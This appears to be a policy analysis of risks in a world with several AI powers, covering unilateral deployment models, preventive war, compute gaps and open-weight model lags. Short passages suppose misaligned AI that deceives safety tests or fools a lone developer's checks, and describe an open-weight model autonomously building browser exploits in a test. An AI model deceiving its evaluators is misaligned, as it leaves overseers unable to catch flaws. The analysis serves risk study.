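# A World with Many AI Powers: Unilateral Deployment, Great Power War and Weakened Coordination

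## What a world with many AI powers is, and what is feared from it

In a multipolar AI world, several states or companies hold advanced artificial intelligence and none can override all the others. Its opposite is a unipolar world, where one actor can impose its will on everyone else. People who study the risks of AI worry about both. A single dominant power might turn tyrannical, with nobody left to resist it. Several powers might go to war or fail to agree on rules they all need, or one of them might be reckless enough to endanger the rest.

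Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. Dafoe (2022) thought that in the coming decades AI might change welfare, wealth and power more than the industrial or nuclear revolution did. Superintelligence is AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it similarly and write that AI researchers now anticipate it. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent, for instance by doing ordinary office and laboratory work very cheaply and in enormous volume.

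A world with several powers becomes a world with one when somebody gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a study of artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, this advantage depends on the size of the gap in capabilities, not on who reaches superintelligence first. An American superintelligence that arrived a week before a Chinese one would not automatically make the United States supreme.

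*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) defines a world as unipolar only if one actor could behave with impunity even if the rest of the world united against it. The United States did not meet this standard even in the years after the Cold War, because other states and some corporations were still strong enough to check it. Bales concludes that human civilisation has always been multipolar, so the new element in a world with many AI powers would be the AI.

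Scholars of international relations call a world with two great powers bipolar and keep "multipolar" for three or more. Segal follows that usage in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. He describes the AI world as currently bipolar, with the United States and China dominant, and says the European Union, the Gulf States, India, Japan and South Korea hope to make it multipolar. In this report, "multipolar" also covers a world with two powers, because two are enough for a war or a failed treaty. The drawback of this wider usage is that a finding about five powers may not hold for two.

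### People as powers, and machines as powers

Bales assumes that humans and human institutions, such as governments and corporations, hold the power and use AI as a tool. Other writers consider a world where the AI systems are themselves the powers. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, contrasts a single AI agent that outgrows all rivals with a lasting balance among many agents that compete and cooperate. Clarke (2022), in *Classifying sources of AI x-risk*, puts conflict between powerful AI systems in a separate category from the ways AI could make human conflict more likely or more severe. The three claims below are mainly about powers that people direct. The distinction is not sharp, because a government that lets AI systems plan its campaigns and conduct its negotiations still directs them formally, but perhaps not in practice.

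Whether a company can be a power is also debatable. Segal thinks the leading AI developers already are geopolitical actors, because they understand the technology better than their regulators do and pay for most of it. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. But the government can punish these companies even while it depends on them. When Anthropic and the Pentagon clashed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. So the United States may count as one AI power or as several, depending on how firmly the government controls the industry.

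### The three claims

Each claim compares a world with many AI powers to an alternative, and may be true for one alternative but false or inapplicable for another. The harms considered range up to existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

Unilateral deployment is the release or use of an AI system, or of a technology made with it, without the consent of others who bear the risk. The claim is that a catastrophic deployment is more likely when many actors can make one than when only one or a few control the same technology. Suppose that ten developers have models that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, a use of AI that both Clarke and Bales list among their worries. Nine keep their models behind filters, but the tenth believes that the benefits to medicine outweigh the danger and publishes its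 model for anyone to download, so the other nine's filters no longer protect anyone.

A much milder case already exists. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment by the research organisation Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Software developers often publish a security fix before it reaches users, and an attacker can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. GLM 5.3 did this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each and without human help, and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. The researchers worked in an offline test environment and could not repeat the result with Chrome. Stolen files are far from a catastrophe, but the experiment shows that anyone with a modest budget can now do something that recently required expertise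 or privileged access.

One fear is that great powers are more likely to fight each other when several of them hold advanced AI. This is true almost by definition if the comparison is with a settled unipolar world, which has no second great power to fight (though a war may occur on the way to it). It is more informative to compare them with the same powers without advanced AI. Hendrycks and colleagues do this when they claim that destabilising developments in AI could upset the balance of power and raise the odds of great-power conflict.

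In one hypothetical scenario, an American company automates most of its own AI research, and Chinese intelligence sees a gap of a few months begin to widen every week. IAPS examines the proposition that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or the country would cease to be a great power. Chinese leaders who believe this have a motive for preventive war, a war begun by a side that expects to be weaker later. They might bomb data centres while they still can, and American leaders who foresee the attack might strike first. The fear in this scenario is that a multipolar world is about to end. IAPS considers disempowerment unlikely if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, and in that case China would have less reason to start a preventive war.

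War could also break out without any one side pulling ahead. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that automated research would produce new military technologies so fast that some of the conditions that now keep the peace would disappear. Clarke's example is an AI that makes it easier to find and destroy previously secure nuclear launch facilities.

The remaining claim is that cooperation gets harder as the powers' interests diverge. Compared with fewer powers, or with powers whose interests are closer, they would find fewer agreements that all of them prefer to no agreement, and they would have weaker reasons to keep the ones they sign. A single dominant power would need no treaties, although its factions would still have to settle their differences.

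Anthropic and others hold that AI which builds its own successors is dangerous enough to warrant speed limits on frontier development. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note of 2 December 2026 on American technology controls, argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept that the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, which leads to tighter controls on chips. The Chinese government, meanwhile, is trying to end its dependence on American chips. These positions could lead to deadlock in a few years. In this scenario, both governments want a slower race, but Washington will sign only limits that keep it ahead, and Beijing, which has its own chips by then, will sign only limits that let it draw level, so no agreement satisfies both.

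In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) disputes the premise that the United States cannot slow down alone, arguing that pacing looks feasible because the real American advantage is having roughly nine times China's AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research.

### What would lead to many powers, and what to one

Much depends on how fast a lead grows compared with how fast it leaks.

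A lead could grow through recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. According to IAPS, once one group automates AI research, its better systems do more research, which yields still better systems, so a small initial lead could expand rapidly. If automation made progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal what used to be thirty months of work. Rhodium Group judges that full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human intervention, is not yet possible but may be near. It says the fundamental question in the American debate over controls is whether full self-improvement would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or work gradually.

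Millidge expects the gradual course and a multipolar outcome. Extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, hardware sets physical limits, and the gaps between competitors are narrow, so rivals would probably reach comparable capabilities before the leader could get too far ahead. Weaker powers can also form a coalition against a leader. Millidge acknowledges that much depends on the balance of offence and defence in cyberwarfare, meaning how hard it is to attack successfully compared with defending. If attacking is easy, a short lead might be enough for the leader to disable everyone else.

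Concentrated chips favour one power, or at least one country. Segal writes that the middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep needing colossal amounts of energy, computing power and capital, and can also improve themselves. China's position is better than theirs but still weak. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each chip by the number of chips and find that Huawei, China's leading designer, will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as its American competitor Nvidia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They project that Huawei's centre will remain far behind until at least 2028.

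A developer can lose its lead in AI in several ways. Most openly, it can publish its model's weights. Rivals can also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. In written testimony to the US House committee on competition with China in April 2026, Kyle Chan described distillation as a way for Chinese developers to make up for scarce computing power. Rivals can also obtain smuggled chips. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China registered $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia registered only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. The mismatch is consistent with large-scale smuggling but does not prove it. Stealing a leading model's weights would be quicker than any of these routes, since the thief would have the model itself.

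Policy can widen or narrow the gap in computing capacity between the United States and China. Rhodium Group compares the capacity installed in the United States with all the capacity Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington strikes deals with Beijing and lets Chinese firms rent American capacity, the ratio falls to between three and five by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio is between five and seventeen, depending on how well China's own chip production goes.

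### Who holds frontier AI in December 2026

A few American companies hold the best models available to the public, and these models are very close in capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, on Epoch AI's figures, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. The lead lasted about a week. By 17 November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, put the two models together at the top of the index. A separate ranking, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), has Fable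 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. None of these models is superintelligent as defined above. Hong tested six models, including the two leaders, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Open-weight models trail the best publicly available proprietary models by a few months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagships were two to six months behind at launch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual lag at about four months on two different measures. Raschka cautions that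 the true lag could be longer, because developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. The lag matters for the claim about unilateral deployment because it means that anyone with enough hardware may be able to match what the best public models can do, whether helpful or harmful, within half a year.

Because Kimi is Chinese, its 93-day gap is also some evidence of the balance between the two countries. Other estimates are larger. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, spoke in October of a lead of about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Dan Wang gives six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November article from the Hoover Institution. Only Raschka's figure is a measurement, but the other two may allow for strengths that a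 comparison of public scores misses.

Judged by today's models, which are only months apart, the world is multipolar, but computing power is far more unequal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. Wang gives the same ratio of roughly seven to one. No single company controls the American share, and Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not. Still, computing power may be a better guide to the future than current models because, as Parrack argues, the more research AI does, the more closely having more chips resembles having more researchers.

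Nobody has observed a world in which several powers hold transformative AI, so all the evidence about it is indirect. It consists of formal models, informal arguments, simulated crises, the history of earlier rivalries and weapons, how developers and governments have handled the weaker AI they already have, and forecasts. Applying any of this evidence to the world people fear requires extrapolation, much more for some kinds than for others.

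## Why more actors can mean more harmful deployments: the probability models

The claim that a harmful deployment becomes more likely as the number of AI powers grows rests mainly on probability. If any one actor can release something that affects everybody, the outcome depends on the least careful actor, and the least careful of ten will usually be less careful than the least careful of two. Two well-known arguments make this precise, one in which all the actors mean well but sometimes misjudge, and another that adds a few who want destruction.

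### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects a net benefit and goes ahead, which cools the climate for all twenty. No country is selfish, but the one that acts is the one with the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of twenty estimates is probably too favourable. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overvalued the goods.

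The model behind the story is short. Let V be the true value of an action to everyone, and let N actors each be able to take it. Each actor sees V plus a random error, and acts if the sum is above zero. Let F be the chance that a single actor abstains. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N abstain is F multiplied by itself N times, so the chance that at least one acts is

P = 1 − F^N

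Suppose the action is harmful, with V = −1, and errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor then goes ahead only if its error exceeds 1, which happens 16% of the time, so F is 0.84. With five actors, the chance that somebody acts is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. As N grows, P approaches 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves in a note that the only exception is when errors have an upper limit and the action is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

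How often actors go ahead depends on the size of the harm relative to the spread of their errors. If V is −3 and the standard deviation of the errors stays at 1, one actor goes ahead about 0.1% of the time and at least one of ten does about 1.3% of the time. The curse is therefore severe for close calls and weak for plainly terrible ideas. But Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks people often can't recognise a catastrophe in advance. A small chance of an extreme harm leaves little data to learn from, so people fall back on their own models and reach very different views. If V is −3 but the standard deviation of the errors is also 3, the figures return to 16%, 58% and 82% for one, five and ten actors.

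Having more actors also makes it more likely that someone will take a good action. When V = +1, a lone actor wrongly passes up the action 16% of the time, but five independent actors almost never all pass it up. The effect reverses when any one actor can block the action, as with a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The outcome then depends on the most pessimistic estimate, and too few good actions go ahead.

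### The vulnerable world

Bostrom later considered what happens when some actors do not mean well. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade.

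The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone abhors. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Finally, people's motives vary widely. Many actors are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

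A world can be vulnerable in four ways, and the number of actors matters differently in each:

- Type-1: destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will almost certainly bring it about. Bostrom's example is a history in which nuclear bombs turned out to be simple to make. Every extra person with access adds to the danger.
- Type-2a: powerful actors have strong incentives to use destructive force, as they would if whoever launched a nuclear attack first escaped retaliation. Two powers are enough.
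- Type-2b: a great many actors each gain from doing something slightly harmful, and the total is devastating, as with carbon emissions in a much more sensitive climate.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors would go ahead with it because they misjudge the risk. A sole power could blunder into this as easily as fifty.

The number of actors matters most in Type-1. Suppose that each holder of a catastrophic technology has a 0.1% chance per year of using it, whether through malice, madness or accident, and that these chances are independent. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one use is 5% with a single holder, 22% with five and 92% with fifty. Defences that stop nine attempts in ten cut each holder's yearly chance of success to 0.01%, which lowers the 50-year risk from fifty holders to 22%.

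Nobody has measured the 0.1% yearly chance, and the total risk is as sensitive to it as to the number of holders. One reckless holder with a yearly chance of 0.5% would be about as dangerous as five moderately careful holders at 0.1% each.

For technologies that individuals can use, the relevant population is far larger than the number of AI powers. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be more than 8,000 people worldwide. He estimates that halving their number might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because the number of such people needed to cause a catastrophe with a future technology is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. For the same reason, modest cuts in the number of actors who hold a technology may reduce the risk only slightly.

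### What an AI power might deploy

The curse fits the publication of a model's weights very closely, because anyone who has the weights can publish them, one publication is enough, and nobody can undo it. Bostrom and colleagues give a parallel from before the internet. Perhaps only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret, but in 1979 the staff of the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War and that breaking it would do more good than harm.

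Publication also creates new holders, so the two risks compound. Suppose that five developers hold a dangerous model, that each judges publication by the rule above with V = −1, and that publication would raise the number of holders from five to fifty. There is a 58% chance that somebody publishes, which would make the 50-year risk 92%, and a 42% chance that nobody does, which would leave it at 22%. The overall risk is about 62%. The inputs are invented, but they show that one optimistic developer can decide how many holders there will be, which is why openness is so contested in AI policy.

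The formula fits less well for misaligned systems, meaning those that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Developers who release such systems presumably believe they are safe. But if a standard safety test misses some kind of deception, it will do so for every developer who relies on it. The problem is then closer to Type-0, and the number of developers hardly matters. However, developers must decide again whether to release each new model. Five independent decisions by one developer carry the same 58% risk as one decision by each of five developers, so being alone protects a sole power that releases often less than the formula first suggests.

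If AI helps to invent an irreversible technology, the problem of the twenty countries would arise again. Bostrom and colleagues mention gene drives, which spread an altered gene to nearly all of an organism's offspring and so through a wild population. Gene drives could stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they could also damage ecosystems, and scientists disagree about which effect would matter more.

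With weapons, the apocalyptic residual matters more than honest error. Bostrom considers a weapon that a semi-skilled team of five could produce in a year. Most cities would probably survive if each use destroyed part of a city, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if a single use could kill billions. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin considers biological weapons and cyberattacks the most worrying in the near term, because both rely heavily on software and the barriers to their spread are falling. One scenario in the report ends in a "permanently vulnerable world", though Martin describes the report's ratings as initial intuition.

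The number of AI powers is only a rough guide to this danger. One company that sells unrestricted access to its system might add millions of actors capable of a harmful deployment, while five governments that guard their systems closely might add only five.

### Independence, reasoning and motive

All of these figures depend on the actors' errors being independent. If all the actors make the same error, they all act or all abstain, and the risk stays at 16% however many there are. Real cases presumably lie in between. The table shows the chance that at least one actor takes the harmful action (V = −1) under three assumptions about how much of the error variance the actors share.

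| Actors | Nothing in common | Half in common | Everything in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 16% |

Even when actors share half the variance in their errors, ten actors are more than three times as likely as one to produce the harmful action. AI developers read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, which should make their errors more correlated. The errors of rival governments with separate secret programmes would be less correlated.

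The model also treats the actors as a random sample whose errors average to zero. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who judge a project to be bad may never develop the ability to carry it out. If so, those who can act are more optimistic than informed people in general. This seems quite likely for frontier AI, because people who think the technology is too dangerous have an obvious reason not to build it.

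Another objection, made in *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is that informal discussions of the curse tend to leave out that its victims reason naively. Suppose that five researchers must each decide whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a private impression of its value that is right 75% of the time. One of them has a favourable impression. If the other four follow their own impressions, her choice matters only when all four are unfavourable, because otherwise someone else would publish. In that case, the chance that publication is good is under 4%, so she should not publish.

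But the others can reason in the same way. If they all stay silent whatever their impressions, she learns nothing from their silence and has only her own impression to go on. The solution is for each researcher with a favourable impression to publish only some of the time. In the post's example with fifteen researchers, that chance is about 15% each. The post's formulas then imply that a harmful paper gets published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own impression. This caution weakens the curse considerably but doesn't remove it, since a single researcher deciding alone would publish a harmful paper only 25% of the time.

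Bostrom and colleagues discuss this kind of reasoning and doubt that people can manage it in practice. The post cites research on US federal auctions as evidence that some firms can, since companies there adjusted their bids very well. But those companies bid often and soon learned what the goods were worth, and a developer deciding whether to release an unprecedented system gets no such practice.

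Self-interest raises the risk further. Suppose each actor expects a private gain from the harmful action, such as revenue or a lead over a rival, and treats that gain as offsetting half of the total harm. It then acts whenever its error exceeds 0.5 instead of 1. The risk that someone acts rises from 16% to 31% with one actor, and from 58% to 84% with five. Rivalry can also create private gains that a lone power would not have.

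Finally, the formula assumes that all N actors can act from the start. A new AI capability usually begins with the leading developers, perhaps only one or two. If open-weight models keep lagging by as much as they have recently, it could reach anyone with enough hardware within about half a year. The first few months, when the fewest actors have the capability, would then be the best time to prepare defences. Where a use of AI needs enormous computing power, the number of actors capable of it could stay small for much longer.

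### Whether defence keeps up

In the fifty-holder example, defences that stopped nine attempts in ten offset a tenfold increase in holders. Whether such defences will exist depends on the offence–defence balance, especially how it changes as AI makes both sides more capable. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment on both sides often favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

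Their model of software flaws shows why. Suppose a program has ten flaws unknown to its makers, and an attacker and a defender each search for them at random, with equal effort. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it. The attacker can expect 1.6 useful flaws if each side finds two, 2.5 if each finds five, 1.6 again if each finds eight, and none if each finds ten, because the defender has then found them all. Ground invasions follow the same pattern. Small armies leave gaps in a long front that an attacker can break through, but armies large enough to fill the front do not.

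The pattern depends mainly on two conditions. The defender must win wherever its coverage is complete, and it must eventually be able to cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. If one interceptor in five misses, two missiles get through when each side fires ten, and 200 get through when each side fires a thousand, so damage increases as both sides invest more.

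In 2019 Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding to be ambiguous. More searching would help attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which helps the defender. The model assumes that a flaw becomes harmless once a defender discovers it, but users remain vulnerable until they install the fix. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, an open-weight AI model attacked users who had not yet received fixes for flaws that defenders had already found. Defenders therefore need to deliver fixes quickly as well as search effectively.

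Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Defending against these attacks looks harder, because protecting a population requires manufacturing, distribution and consent, none of which automatically speeds up when research does.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack, and finds that they fare worst when attackers have an intermediate advantage rather than a very large one. At that intermediate level, deterrence requires heavy spending, and wars are large when they happen. When attack is very easy, war is likely but tends to be quick and less costly. This finding is somewhat reassuring about conquest, but not about the apocalyptic residual, because those actors are not trying to win anything.

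### Other actors as a check

The formula 1 − F^N counts other actors only as extra sources of danger, although they can also stop harmful projects. If one of ten powers starts such a project and each of the other nine has an independent 30% chance of stopping it, the project survives only 4% of the time. This helps with slow, visible projects, such as a long programme of atmospheric spraying, but not with published model weights, which cannot be recalled after the first few minutes.

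Armstrong thinks that society already keeps the curse in check in many areas. A city might be able to afford a geoengineering project, but it seems very unlikely to start one over the objections of the whole world, and the usual long negotiations would force everyone to compare their estimates. A chemist who sends a doubtful molecule on to the next stage of testing does little harm, because later stages exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong says such protection is missing for disasters too rare for institutions to have learned from, for weakly regulated areas, and for new technologies. Armstrong thinks future AI falls into all three categories.

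A sole power has nobody outside it to stop its mistakes. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues that a single organisation would also search its systems for faults less thoroughly than an ecosystem of rivals and users, and so would be easier for a deceptive AI to fool. In the model, a sole power might therefore have a larger error than each of several competing ones. With V = −1, increasing the standard deviation of a lone actor's errors to 5 would raise its risk of taking a harmful action from 16% to 42%. Random error alone could not raise that risk to 58%, the risk when five ordinary actors decide separately, because an actor whose errors are symmetric around zero takes a harmful action less than half the time. A lone actor could reach 58% only if it were biased towards acting, and it would have no rival to point out the bias.

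The risk is lower if the powers decide together. If five actors with independent errors vote on the harmful action and all respect the result, a majority favours it only 3% of the time. The risk is 16% with one power and 58% with five acting separately. In this model, the danger comes more from separate decisions than from the number of powers, so it matters whether rival powers would ever agree to decide jointly.

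### Remedies and what they cost

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which says that an actor in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to offset the curse. The simplest way to do this is for the actors to share information and discuss their disagreement. That fails when the actors still disagree afterwards, or when the information itself is dangerous.

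Actors who cannot communicate can each require a more favourable estimate before they act. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, four actors do best if each acts only on an estimate above 1 instead of above zero. For a harmful action with V = −1, this cuts the risk that at least one of them takes it from about 50% to 9%. However, they also miss an equally good action 6% of the time, which four naive actors would almost never do.

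The actors can also defer to a law, an institution or a vote. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the pause held until they met at Asilomar the following year. But a vote among the countries able to deploy a technology excludes everyone else who would live with the result, including countries that chose not to develop it. National law may only shift the problem from individual actors to countries, since the most permissive country then decides for all.

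Deferring to the group can also stop good actions. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds other dissenters, including Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false. The post argues that people already conform too much and that a general principle of conformity would slow progress further.

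Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might have done harm if people had always followed it. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that the curse may have usefully counteracted excessive deference to authority. The examples also differ from a dangerous AI release. Semmelweis's colleagues could test his advice and drop it if it failed. Petrov held back instead of acting, so his case supports giving many people the power to stop a launch rather than to order one.

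None of this restrains somebody who wants destruction. For Type-1 vulnerabilities, Bostrom thinks the general solution is extremely effective preventive policing, and describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones while AI monitors for suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, it would cost less than 1% of world GDP. Policing within states would not stop the states themselves, so Type-2a vulnerabilities also call for strong global governance. Bostrom lists narrower measures too, such as slowing the most dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, or having a few closely monitored companies provide DNA synthesis as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machine. Similarly, an AI developer can provide access to a model instead of publishing its weights.

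The general solution could have enormous downsides. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress. Martin warns of "mission creep", in which surveillance that was necessary against rogue users of AI expands into totalitarian control. Waiting until the danger is obvious would postpone these risks, but a surveillance system takes years to build, and Bostrom thinks the warning might come only days or hours ahead. One compromise is to build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but the next government would still have it ready to use.

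## Why powers with advanced AI might go to war: the bargaining model

Unlike the release of a dangerous model, which takes only one careless developer, a war takes at least two sides. It usually leaves each side worse off than some settlement would have, because fighting kills people and destroys part of what they are fighting over. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments that know this in advance don't agree to roughly the terms a war would produce and avoid the losses. Much of the argument about AI and great-power war builds on Fearon's answer.

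### The range of possible deals

Imagine two states, A and B, in dispute over something they can divide, such as territory, with a total value of 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and B wins all of it with probability 1 − p. War costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B. A can expect p − c_A from war, so it prefers any deal that gives it more. B can expect 1 − p − c_B, so it would rather let A have anything up to p + c_B than fight. Both therefore do at least as well as in a war if A's share lies in the range

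[p − c_A, p + c_B]

The range is c_A + c_B wide, so it exists whenever war costs anything. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

An explanation of war between rational governments must show why they did not reach a deal inside this range. Fearon gives three possible reasons. Each side may have private information about its strength or willingness to fight, and a reason to lie about it. The two sides may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would help both but one cannot trust the other to keep it later. Or the stakes may be indivisible, like a throne that only one prince can occupy. The model leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who gain from war while others bear the losses, although Fearon thinks these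 matter a great deal in practice.

### A rival on the rise

Preventive war comes from a commitment problem. In a simple example, two sides dispute a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. War reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for both periods. One side is in decline, and its chance of victory falls from 0.8 in the first period to 0.2 in the second.

If the declining side attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If it waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize in the first period, worth 1. In the second period the rival is stronger and needs to offer only what a war would then be worth to the declining side, 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1 to the declining side, so it attacks.

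Both sides would do better with a fixed split of 0.8 to 0.2 in each period. The declining side would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising side 0.4 instead of 0.3. But the rising side could demand 0.9 in the second period, and nobody could hold it to its promise to accept 0.2. The table shows the declining side's prospects in this case and in two milder ones.

| Chance of victory now | Chance in the second period | Value of war now | Most that peace can offer |
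|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

As Fearon stresses, the declining side in the example fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It never expects an attack. The two sides also agree completely about who is stronger and when, so better intelligence would not prevent this war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that a large and rapid shift in power is the common mechanism behind preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over things that confer power. Disputes over advanced chips seem to belong in the last group, since a government that lets a rival have more chips will later face a stronger rival.

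AI could make the shift in power rapid and permanent. States that break treaties today risk losing trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, argues that this deterrent disappears if one country gains a decisive strategic advantage, because by definition nobody can then punish it for breaking earlier promises. The post estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which develops superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage, though this is a personal judgement. If the rising country could guarantee that it would share the wealth and leave others alone, its rivals would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war.

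Permanence greatly lowers the chance of victory at which war becomes worthwhile for the declining side. Suppose a prize worth 1 per period recurs for ten periods, and after the first the rising side can take everything without a fight. Peace is then worth at most 1 to the declining side. If the winner of a war now keeps the prize for all ten periods, war is worth ten times the declining side's chance of victory, minus the cost of 0.1. War is therefore the better choice if that chance is above 11%.

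### What a rival cannot see

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore both expect to win. In the $100 game, if each side thinks it has a 75% chance of winning, each demands at least $55 and no split satisfies both. With these costs, no deal is possible once the two estimates add up to more than 140%.

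*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* notes that satellite images give a state a fair idea of a rival's data centres but little idea of the algorithms running in them, and that states will know even less about their rivals' AI if developers keep their best models internal for longer. Spies inside the leading project could supply much of the missing information.

Only some of this uncertainty strictly fits Fearon's model. A government has private information about unreleased AI models in its own country. The difficulty of measuring AI, however, affects both sides alike, and fully rational governments with the same evidence should reach the same estimate. If their estimates differ, the cause is human error, which may be just as dangerous.

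The stronger side can lose its advantage by proving its strength to avoid war. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russia underrated the Japanese army. Fearon explains that the Russians would not have believed Japan if it had simply announced its strength, and that explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Hidden cyber intrusion is a clearer case of the same difficulty. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an opponent has compromised its systems. Suppose A has planted software in B's command network that raises A's chance of victory from 50% to 95%. In the $100 game, A now accepts no less than $75, while B still believes the odds are even and concedes at most $70. A could reveal the intrusion to justify its demand, but B would then remove the software.

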